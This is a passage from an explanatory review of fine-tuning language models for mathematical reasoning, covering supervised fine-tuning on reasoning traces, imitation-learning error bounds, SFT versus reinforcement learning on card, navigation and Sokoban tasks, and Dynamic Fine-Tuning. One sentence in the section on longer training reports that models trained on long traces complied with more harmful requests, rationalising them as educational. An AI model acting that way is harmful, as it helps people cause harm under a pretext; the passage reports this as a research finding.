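Some of these scores are far below the published ones. Sun and colleagues point out that published scores sometimes come from a single run, which can be lucky. Scores also depend heavily on the method of measurement. For the Qwen model before fine-tuning, the three papers report 26.7%, 16.5% and 14.6% on the same exam.

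### Medium problems: any branch of mathematics will do

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model themselves on R1's traces to find out what in the data made the difference. They kept only traces with correct answers and trained for five epochs with 32 examples per batch. These settings determine the number of updates given below.

| Traces | Updates | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | All 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
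| 100 | 16 | 8.8 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 31 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 31.3 |
| 500 | 78 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 156 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 313 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 781 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,563 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 3,125 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 63.8 |

Fine-tuning on between 500 and 1,000 reasoning traces was enough for models to solve medium problems about 90% of the time. The subject of the traces hardly mattered, since models trained only on algebra, only on calculus or only on logic puzzles all solved between 87% and 93% of these problems. The kind of trace mattered more, as models did worse when trained on the shortest traces or on Gemini's traces for the same questions.

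Medium problems are defined as those a lightly fine-tuned model usually solves, so high scores for s1.1 and LIMO are expected. The more informative result is that models trained on quite different subjects could solve the same ten problems.

These models also solved the problems in much the same way as R1. GPT-4o-mini compared summaries of their solutions with summaries of R1's, and rated about half the pairs almost identical and the rest mostly similar. If the problems have one obvious method, that may explain some of the similarity.

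Sun and colleagues conclude that careful selection adds little. Training on a set chosen for its similarity to the test problems gave 56.0% overall, against 55.7% for a mixed set. But a set chosen to be dissimilar gave only 49.6%, so content had some effect. On the hard tier, training on geometry gave 37.2% and training on calculus gave 18.0%. The mixed set was also partly selected, because it used the longest traces available, and s1's selection favoured long traces too. Training on random traces of ordinary length still reached about 90% on medium problems, so the conclusion holds for that tier.

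### Hard problems: slow gains and an uncertain ceiling

Accuracy on hard problems rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of traces, so each doubling added a similar number of points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 traces added 23.7 points. At that pace, a million traces would have brought accuracy close to 100%, but OpenThinker2 reached only 64.6% with about that many. Sun and colleagues describe this as a plateau at about 65%.

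The evidence for that figure is weak. The paper's own runs peaked at 52.1%, and the public models with 114,000 and 800,000 traces scored about the same. OpenThinker2 has the most data and the best score of any model in the table trained only with SFT on traces. The results therefore show that progress slowed, but not where it would stop. The public models also differ in their data and settings, not only in the number of traces.

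Some of the apparent benefit of more data may come from longer training, because every model was trained for five epochs and larger datasets therefore meant more updates. The model trained on 100 traces had only 16 updates and did worse than the original Qwen model. More epochs might have helped it, since Kopiczko and colleagues found that many passes over a small set of traces can beat one pass over a large set.

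QwQ-32B and STILL-3 scored higher than OpenThinker2 on hard problems, which suggests that RL or external tools can take a model past this level. But the test had only 12 problems, with eight attempts at each. Out of 96 attempts, QwQ-32B got 68 right, STILL-3 got 70 and OpenThinker2 got 62, and gaps of six or eight answers could easily be chance. R1 has a clearer lead, with 75 correct answers, but it is a much larger model.

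The analysis used one base model, mostly one teacher and only 30 problems. A repeat on the 2025 AIME showed the same general pattern, with near-perfect scores on medium problems after 1,000 traces and a roughly logarithmic rise on hard ones. Qwen2.5 came out before that exam, so its pretraining can't have included the problems. The researchers again sorted the problems into difficulty tiers using the models' own results.

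Training sets have since grown, but recipes such as *Rufus-Air* also include reinforcement learning, so their final scores don't measure how much fine-tuning on reasoning traces alone would improve accuracy on the hard tier.

### Multiplying the steps of a solution

Fine-tuning on small sets of traces let models solve hard problems, but not reliably. After training on 1,000 geometry traces, the Qwen model solved 90% of the exam's problems at least once in 32 attempts, while R1 reached 90% in eight. The Qwen model's average accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 78.8% for R1.

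Sun and colleagues attribute the unreliability to the length of the solutions and the amount of calculation, as on GSM8K, though the steps here are much harder. In problem 1, a triangle ABC with sides 5, 9 and 10 is inscribed in a circle. The tangents to the circle at B and C meet at D, and the line AD crosses the circle again at P. The task is to find AP. The researchers split a solution with coordinates into four questions, included the results of the earlier steps in each, and asked each question eight times.

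| Step | LIMO (%) | s1.1 (%) | QwQ-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the coordinates of A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Find the circle's centre and radius | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Find D | 87.5 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Find AP | 25.0 | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| Product of the four | 19.1 | 32.8 | 87.5 |
| Measured on the whole problem | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75.0 |

For LIMO, the product is

1 × 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.25 ≈ 0.191

The measured 12.5% is one success in eight attempts, and a true rate of 19.1% would give one success or none about half the time. The result is consistent with the formula, but eight attempts are too few to reveal a moderate error in it. Most of LIMO's failures come from the last step, so length alone is not the main problem here.

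The formula assumes that the model follows these particular steps and can't recover from a mistake. These assumptions may not hold for a tetrahedron problem on the same exam. LIMO failed all eight attempts at one of the problem's three steps, which makes the product zero, yet it solved the whole problem once. It may have found another route, or its true success rate on that step may be low but not zero.

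### Does imitation get worse with length?

SFT on traces is a form of imitation learning, so in the worst case, exposure bias makes total error grow as the square of the solution's length. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a general bound of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

Their bound, as stated in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the learner errs there with probability ε. Over H steps, each worth at most one point, the learner then falls short of the expert by at most about

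min(H, εH²)

The square comes from a short calculation. The chance that the first mistake happens at step h is at most ε, and in the worst case the learner earns nothing from then on, losing H − h + 1 points. Adding this up over all the steps gives

ε · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε · H(H + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 5.05 points over 100 steps and 20.1 points over 200. If mistakes had no later effects, it would be 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 points over 200.

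*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that this relation between ε and the loss can't be improved for plain imitation. But the argument takes ε as given and leaves out how many demonstrations the learner has seen. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, started from the number of demonstrations, n, and from the cross-entropy loss. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's shortfall is at most

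8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the maximum reward for one attempt, and |Π| is the number of strategies the learner chooses from. The solution length H does not appear in the bound. In a competition that scores only the final answer, R is 1, and doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound regardless of solution length. If every step earns up to one point, R equals H, and the bound grows linearly with length, not quadratically.

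The improvement comes from treating each demonstration as a whole. The cross-entropy loss sums over all the tokens of a solution, so minimising it limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in it. A departure can reduce performance by at most R. This is consistent with the multiplication across steps, because the error per step can change with the length of the demonstrations.

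The bound assumes that the expert again acts predictably, that one of the learner's possible strategies matches the expert exactly, and that every step uses the same parameters, as in a transformer. If each step had its own parameters, log|Π| would grow with H and the old dependence on length would return. If the expert's choices vary at random, as they do in traces sampled from R1, the main term shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

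Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the learner's shortfall did not grow with length. In a simplified test of text generation, length also made little difference, though the results were less clear.

For AIME, the theorem mainly shows that long solutions don't in principle rule out successful imitation. It can't be used to predict the score of a 32-billion-parameter student, because the student may be unable to match R1 exactly and the test problems may be harder than most of its training examples. The theorem also bounds only the gap between the student and the expert. R1 got 78.1% on the hard tier, so even a perfect imitation of it would miss more than a fifth of those problems.

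### The four hardest problems

In the researchers' tests, no public model trained only with SFT on traces solved an extremely hard problem. A few of the researchers' own models did so on about 1% of attempts. STILL-3 scored 25%, which is equivalent to solving one of the four extremely hard problems every time. These figures are for models from early 2025, and the strongest models now work on mathematics far beyond AIME.

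Sun and colleagues questioned R1 to see what went wrong, assuming that models trained on its traces would share its limits. In one problem, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the solver must find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. The easy way is to count colourings by the number of blue corners. With three or fewer, every colouring works, which gives 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93. With four, 22 colourings work, and with five or more none do, so the probability is (93 + 22)/256 = 115/256.

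R1 kept sorting the cases by angle of rotation, which leads to a long calculation with overlapping cases. Advice to choose a method with less calculation did not help, but telling it to sort by the arrangement of blue corners did. R1 could do each part of this workable plan but did not choose the plan itself. When the researchers asked only about four blue corners, it correctly found 22.

Another problem asks how often two curves cross. When asked a follow-up question, R1 reached 384 but rejected it as impossibly large, although the correct answer is 385. On a problem about rectangles inside a 12-sided figure, even explicit hints about symmetry did not help. Training on more R1 traces would presumably do little to fix such errors, since the traces contain them.

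### Do traces teach a skill or bring one out?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that 1,000 examples merely activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) says this of s1 more firmly, calling the ability latent in the pretrained weights. Ye and colleagues similarly extend LIMA's hypothesis, arguing that a few good traces are enough if the model already has the knowledge and enough room to write out its reasoning.

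LIMO also fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size whose pretraining included weaker mathematical data, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME, against 57.1% for the newer model. Pretraining clearly matters a great deal, but that would be expected whether traces teach new skills or elicit existing ones. LIMO's results in Chinese are better evidence on that question. The training data had no Chinese problems, yet fine-tuning raised the score on Chinese graduate entrance questions from 48.2% to 73.4%.

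In their survey of October 2026, Yu and colleagues describe evidence for and against the view that models fine-tuned on reasoning traces mainly copy their format. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues found that even ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, which suggests that the model was copying a format. Other work cited in the survey found that disrupting the structure of traces did more harm than corrupting their content. However, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) and Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) found that SFT can increase the number of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on written reasoning could combine simple skills to solve more complex problems.

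The AIME results show a similar increase. In eight attempts at each problem, the original Qwen model solved 10 of the 30 at least once, and OpenThinker solved 25. But eight attempts are too few to tell whether a model can't solve a problem or just rarely does. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average needs about 693 attempts to have an even chance of solving it at least once.

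On medium problems, a few hundred traces from almost any branch of mathematics had nearly the same effect, which is strong evidence that fine-tuning elicits ability the model already had. Traces of logic puzzles can't have taught the model geometry, but they could have shown it how to work at length and check its work. On hard problems, the gains continued up to about 10,000 traces. This looks more like practice that makes each step more reliable, which also doesn't require the model to learn new mathematics.

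Training on correct solutions may also fail to teach a model how to recover from mistakes. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Wei and Kim (2026) in which models trained only on the shortest correct paths did not learn to backtrack from a wrong turn, while models trained with RL did.

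## A card game and a navigation task: supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared SFT with RL on a card game and a navigation task whose rules they could change after training. Under the changed rules, RL improved the model's scores and SFT lowered them every time. The paper's title became a popular summary of the difference between the two methods. Later papers found that SFT can do much better under changed conditions when the training data includes varied prompts, reasoning traces or more solutions, or when training runs for more epochs. But much of the best training data in those papers came from models already trained with RL.

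### The two tasks

In the card game, called GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each card's value once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand had at least one of them. The prompt always stated these values.

In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real city streets. During training, it chose turns by compass direction, such as "northwest". In the test, it had to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right".

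Both tasks had a text version and an image version, so Chu and colleagues could also change how the cards and routes looked. In the card game, they trained on black suits and tested on red ones. In the navigation task, they trained on routes in New York and tested on routes from nine cities around the world.

Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B a round of SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. The SFT examples paired each prompt with an ideal answer and no long reasoning. In RL, a program checked each answer and returned the result to the model, which could then try again, with up to five attempts in the card game and two in navigation.

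| Task | What changed in the test | Before (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | value of face cards | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | value of face cards | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | words for directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | words for directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, images | colour of the suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
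| Navigation, images | city | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The third and fourth rows count correct steps, and the others count hands solved or routes completed.

The direction of the results is consistent, but some of the differences are small. After RL, the model still failed 85% of the text hands under the new rule. The test in other cities has only 18 routes, so SFT's drop from 16.7% to 11.1% means the model completed two routes instead of three. After RL it completed 14, which is a much clearer result.

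SFT generally did well under the training rules, except in the card game with images. There, ten more runs with other settings never got far past 30%, while RL kept improving. SFT also made the model worse at recognising the cards. Chu and colleagues suspect that the model fitted the many tokens of the calculation and learned too little from the few that name the cards.

### One hand under two rules

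Suppose the hand is an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. With the king worth 10, a solution is

10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24

With the king worth 13, the same formula gives 13 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 33. The model needs a different one:

(13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24

A model that has learned that a king is always 10 will still use 10 in its formula after the king's value changes. Its arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong because the hand contains no 10. Chu and colleagues show the same kind of failure in navigation. The model was told to turn right to face northwest and was allowed to answer only "left" or "right", but it answered "northwest".

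Every training prompt used the same sentence to give the value of the face cards. A model that ignores that sentence can therefore reach the same cross-entropy loss as one that uses it, just as a model could do well on MNLI by counting shared words.

However, RL also trained on a single rule, and its reward doesn't distinguish between the two models either, so rewarding correct answers can't fully explain why RL did better. A likelier explanation is that the starting model could already follow a new rule some of the time, and RL changed it less than SFT did, as in experiments on forgetting.

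### Why RL still needed SFT

When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original model on the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers. In one case it began writing a Python program to search for the solution and ran out of space. The checking program could not find an answer in this output, so RL had nothing to reinforce. A round of SFT fixed the format. Chu and colleagues note that the DeepSeek-R1 team succeeded without SFT, and attribute this to the different base model.

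Too much SFT was also a problem. One navigation checkpoint had overfitted so badly that it got less than 1% of steps right under the new rule, and RL could not restore the lost ability.

RL's gains also depended on repeated attempts. With equal computation, it raised the score under the new card rule by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts per hand, 2.99 with five, and 0.48 with one. Some of RL's advantage may therefore come from practice at using feedback. To test this, Chu and colleagues ran SFT on examples that included mistakes and the checker's messages, and performance under the new rule still fell. They concluded that SFT causes the memorisation whatever the data. But those examples all used the same rule, so they gave the model no more reason to read the rule.

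### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for the same difference in more realistic conditions. They tested whether more than 20 open reasoning models that were strong in mathematics had also improved at other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, coding and planning, and at tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. Models trained with RL on mathematics tended to improve at both, while models trained with SFT often got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning.

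Public models differ in data and base model as well as training method, so a survey of them is weak evidence about the effect of the method alone. Huan and colleagues also found that the RL models stayed closer to their base models, which fits the link between forgetting and KL divergence.

### Varied prompts and reasoning traces

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argued that the fixed prompt had caused much of the failure. They repeated the card game with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right" in the Sokoban training data, but had new names in the tests, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

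After ordinary SFT, both models scored 0% with the new names. Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" test, in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring accepted only the old ones. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, almost as high as on the original puzzles. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they answered in the old words. Llama also kept following the old rule in the card game. When the prompt set all face cards to 5, it solved no hands under that rule, but its answers were correct for 68% of hands when face cards were scored as 10.

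The remedy was to vary the prompt. In Sokoban, every training example used random words for the four moves and explained what the words meant. In the card game, the value of the face cards changed from example to example. Lin and colleagues also tried training on reasoning traces instead of bare answers. The table shows the share of hands that Llama solved.

| Training | Training rule (%) | Face cards worth 5 (%) | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 (%) | Numbers from 14 to 19 (%) | Five cards (%) |
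|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Reasoning traces | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| Reasoning traces, varied prompts | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

The middle column shows results on Chu and colleagues' own test, where varied prompts alone barely helped. The test combines a new rule with calculations on numbers above 10, which never appeared in the training hands. Varied prompts taught the model to read the rule, but it could do the new calculations only after training on reasoning traces. Traces alone raised the score from 0% to 86%, so they account for much more of the improvement on this test than varying the prompts does. In Sokoban the prompts mattered more. Llama trained on traces alone solved only 21% to 43% of puzzles with renamed moves, but it solved at least 95% when the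 prompts varied too.

SFT with traces and varied prompts beat RL on most of these tests, but the comparison favours SFT in some ways. After RL, Llama solved even the basic Sokoban task only 43% of the time, so beating RL there means little. Lin and colleagues took the reasoning traces from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct answers. Their RL runs, like Chu and colleagues', got almost no reward until the models had been through a few steps of SFT.

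### A dip and a recovery

Huan and colleagues had trained only briefly. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) began by reproducing the earlier result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base for one epoch on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces. The model became much better at mathematics, but gained little on some other tests and got worse at following instructions.

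They then continued to eight epochs. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first, recovered, and ended above those of the original model.

| Test | Before (%) | After eight epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 14.7 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 37.5 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | 44.1 | 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, many subjects | 61.8 | 74.4 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 64.2 | 68.9 |

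Answer length did the opposite, growing sharply early in training and then shrinking. When its answers were longest, the model kept exploring routes that led nowhere. Some answers may also have hit the length limit, as answers from Kopiczko and colleagues' models did after a single epoch.

Longer training helped only with some datasets and models. Training on NuminaMath, a set of lower-quality solutions, cut the 14-billion-parameter model's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on traces from Countdown, a number game much like GeneralPoints, raised the programming score to 43.8% and the science score to 53.0%. Since Countdown contains no science, the model probably learned habits such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and seemed to copy the length of the traces more than the method.

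Along with the improvement, training on long traces made models comply with more harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request must be for educational purposes. Safety declined much less when Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning from the same training data.

These experiments show that SFT on mathematics can improve a model in other subjects. They weaken the claim that SFT only memorises, but we can't tell from improvement over the original model whether RL would have improved it more.

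### Matching the number of solutions

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They pointed out that RL usually trains a model on far more solutions than SFT does. In their RL experiments, Qwen2.5-7B trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and generated eight solutions to each, whereas SFT typically uses one solution per problem. RL raised the model's average score on 12 tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8.

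For SFT, they took solutions from Qwen3-14B, a larger model, and from the model they had just trained with RL.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Solutions for SFT | General score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL model's solutions | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL model and 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
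| SFT on the RL model's solutions | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL model and 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

The larger sets match RL's total number of solutions, right and wrong, so 98,641 of the 138,264 have a wrong final answer. SFT also raised the probability of these wrong solutions. This did no visible harm, and replacing about 10,000 of them with correct solutions left the score almost unchanged, at 43.4. Two other models rated samples of the wrong solutions, and judged the reasoning before the final answer mostly correct in 82% and 91% of cases.

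Hou and colleagues think more solutions help because they show the model more ways to solve a problem. They had a model label the methods in each solution, such as symmetry or proof by contradiction, and identified 138 methods. One solution per problem covered 101 of these, and eight covered 132. With computation held fixed, several epochs on fewer solutions gave lower general scores than one epoch on all of them. Ren and colleagues had found the reverse: eight passes over about 2,560 traces beat one pass over 20,480. Ren and colleagues' long traces from a larger model are probably harder to fit, so repetition may help more with them.

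RL also chooses its training problems in a way that ordinary SFT does not. GRPO, the RL method used here, weights each solution by

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r_i is the solution's reward and the mean is over all solutions to the same problem. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every r_i equals the mean and the problem has no effect on the model. When the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

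1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

which is 99% for p = 0.5 but only 8% for p = 0.01 or 0.99. RL therefore learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty. According to Hou and colleagues, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage in models that process images to this filter. Their own results point the same way. When they left out the problems that RL had never solved, SFT did better on the general tests with only about 10,000 solutions.

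### How far SFT really caught up

In the best mixture, about 124,000 of the 138,000 solutions came from the RL model. Training on the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B alone gave a score of 36.7, seven points below RL, so the amount of data alone did not close the gap. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B-Base, a half-and-half mixture scored 42.6, RL scored 42.5, and Qwen3-14B's solutions alone gave 39.7. Training with the cross-entropy loss can therefore produce a model that generalises as well as an RL model, which contradicts the strongest form of Chu and colleagues' claim. But producing this data required running RL first, so these results don't show that SFT can replace RL.

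The claim that SFT overtook RL is also uncertain. The scores are 44.4 and 43.8, with standard errors of 0.42 and 0.43. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.6 has a standard error of about

√(0.42² + 0.43²) ≈ 0.60

so it could easily be chance. Hou and colleagues also trained each model only once, and another run might give a different order.

Some individual scores suggest a further problem. Questions in MMLU-Pro have up to ten options, so a model that guesses should get about 10% right. After SFT on the smaller set of Qwen3-14B's solutions, the model scored 1.1%. It can hardly have lost so much knowledge, because it scored 42.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, almost the same as the RL model's 42.9%. More likely, its MMLU-Pro answers were unfinished or in a form that the scoring program could not read.

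This greatly affects the averages. Without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, the RL model averages 44.7 on the ten remaining tests and the SFT model trained on the 70/30 mixture averages 44.5, so those two tests account for nearly all of the gap on the full set. One solution per problem may therefore have been enough for SFT to match RL's general reasoning, and the extra solutions may mainly have made the answer format more reliable.

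Part of RL's apparent improvement in reasoning outside mathematics may similarly come from the pretrained model learning to give its answer in the expected form. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, about the level of guessing, and RL raised this to 45.7%. MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and a planning test together account for about four fifths of RL's ten-point gain.

### Features inside the trained models

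In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) support the original claim with evidence from inside the models. They trained two base models with SFT and RL on the same mathematics data.

| Base model | Test | Before (%) | SFT (%) | RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | SciQ, science | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
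| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SciQ, science | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |

To compare the models' internal activations, they used a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. Each feature k has a vector W_k for each model, and the sizes of these vectors show how much the feature belongs to the trained model:

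score_k = ‖W_k, trained‖ / (‖W_k, base‖ + ‖W_k, trained‖)

A score of 0.5 means the two models share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means the feature is almost exclusive to the trained model. Most features scored around 0.5 after either method. But SFT quickly added many specialised features that then stayed mostly the same, while RL made fewer changes and kept adjusting them throughout training.

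Shi and colleagues then collected questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and found a small set of features that were more active in the RL model on every task. Switching these features off made the RL model clearly worse, and strengthening them improved the base model, even on tasks the researchers had not used to find the features.

This is good evidence that the features affect the answers. It is less clear whether they represent reasoning, because a feature for giving an answer in the right format would pass the same test. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test, Qwen3-4B started at chance and gained 30 points from RL, while Qwen2.5-7B started at 77.6% and gained nothing. The SFT models also learned from another model's solutions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the text.

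Self-correction may be a more persistent difference between SFT and RL. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, cite experiments in which models trained with SFT wrote phrases like "Let me recheck" but corrected a wrong answer only 3% to 5% of the time, however many corrections the training data contained. In their own arithmetic tests, RL improved the model's decisions about whether to keep an answer or try again more than it improved the answers. They argue that this is because RL rewards the whole attempt, so a good decision to start again gets the same credit as the calculation that follows. SFT compares the output with a reference text token by token, and that decision is only a few tokens among hundreds.

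### SFT as preparation for RL

Most developers use SFT first and then RL. Hou and colleagues cite work by Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) showing that a model's score after SFT doesn't reliably predict how well it will do after RL. One likely reason is the loss of variety that repeated epochs caused on GSM8K, and Yu and colleagues describe changes to the SFT loss meant to preserve variety for RL. Hou and colleagues also cite evidence from Jin, Luan and colleagues that RL can restore out-of-distribution ability lost during SFT, though it can't always do so, as Chu and colleagues' overfitted checkpoint shows.

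Other researchers have tried to combine the two stages by training on demonstrations and on the model's own attempts at the same time. Several of these mixed methods reported better results than SFT followed by RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces much of that advantage to faults in the SFT runs they used for comparison. For two methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, the cause was bugs in OpenRLHF, an open-source training program. Prefix-RFT reused LUFFY's faulty scores, and the developers of SRFT had chosen poor training settings for SFT. After corrections, the average scores in mathematics were:

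| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| LUFFY | 46.3 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 |
| SRFT | 53.2 |
| SFT alone, corrected | 52.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 |

Without any RL, properly run SFT thus beat three of the four mixed methods, and SFT followed by RL beat all four. The mixed methods' scores are the published ones, so other differences in set-up could explain part of the gap. On tests outside mathematics, however, SRFT came first, with 62.5 against 59.9 for SFT followed by RL.

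## Dynamic Fine-Tuning: changing the cross-entropy loss

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) is a version of SFT that multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token, so that unlikely tokens count for much less. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *On the Generalization of SFT* because they thought the cross-entropy loss was one reason SFT generalises worse than RL. In their mathematics tests, DFT raised models' scores by 1.7 to 7.5 times as many points as ordinary SFT did. Later experiments show that its advantage depends on how much the model already knows about the subject, and that it can almost prevent a model from learning something new.

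### SFT as a policy gradient

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model writes the answer y to the prompt x, and r(y) for the reward. RL increases the expected reward by following the policy gradient

∇J = E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where E is the average over answers sampled from the model. SFT doesn't sample. It has one demonstrated answer, y*, and follows ∇ log π(y* | x).

To compare the two, Wu and colleagues wrote the SFT gradient as a sum over all possible answers. The symbol 1[y = y*] is 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 for every other:

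∇ log π(y* | x) = Σ_y 1[y = y*] · ∇ log π(y | x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y | x) changes nothing:

= Σ_y π(y | x) · ( 1[y = y*] / π(y | x) ) · ∇ log π(y | x)

A sum weighted by the model's probabilities is an average over its samples, so this equals

E[ ( 1[y = y*] / π(y | x) ) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

which is a policy gradient with the reward

r(y) = 1[y = y*] / π(y | x)

An exact copy of the demonstration gets a reward of 1 divided by the model's probability of writing it, and every other answer gets zero. The reward is 10 if the model would write the demonstration once in ten attempts, and a million if it would do so once in a million. Wu and colleagues argue that this reward makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare examples.

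The identity is exact, but it is weaker evidence of instability than it looks. SFT trains on the demonstration directly, without needing the model to sample it, and on average the large reward cancels against the small probability of receiving it. The gradient on the correct token's score has magnitude 1 − p, which can't exceed 1. The remaining question is whether training should give the most weight to the tokens the model assigns the lowest probability.

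### The corrected loss

Wu and colleagues removed the division by multiplying the loss by the same probability. Using the probability of the whole answer would leave almost no training signal, since even 100 tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003. They therefore weighted each token separately:

L = −Σ sg(p_t) · log p_t

Here p_t is the probability of the correct token at position t, and sg, for "stop gradient", means that the program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Since ∇ log p = ∇p / p, the gradient for one token is

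−p · ∇ log p = −∇p

DFT thus raises the probability of the correct token, whereas cross-entropy raises the logarithm of that probability. The weight must be held constant because the loss −p log p would otherwise have the slope −log p − 1. This slope is positive when p is below about 0.37, so training would make unlikely correct tokens even less likely.

In terms of scores, the pull on the correct token changes from 1 − p to p(1 − p).

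| Probability of the correct token | Pull with cross-entropy | Pull with DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

With cross-entropy, the token with probability 0.01 pulls 3.3 times as hard as the one with probability 0.7, but with DFT it pulls about 1/21 as hard. DFT's weight is the same as TALR's with τ set to 1. Most tokens keep most of their weight because a pretrained model gives fairly high probability to most tokens in any text. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) reports an average DFT weight of about 0.8 to 0.86.

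DFT is still supervised fine-tuning, not RL. The model learns to predict each token of the reference solution from the reference tokens before it, and it gets no credit for a good solution that is worded differently.

### Results in mathematics and programming

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. The table shows average accuracy.

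| Model | Before (%) | SFT (%) | DFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
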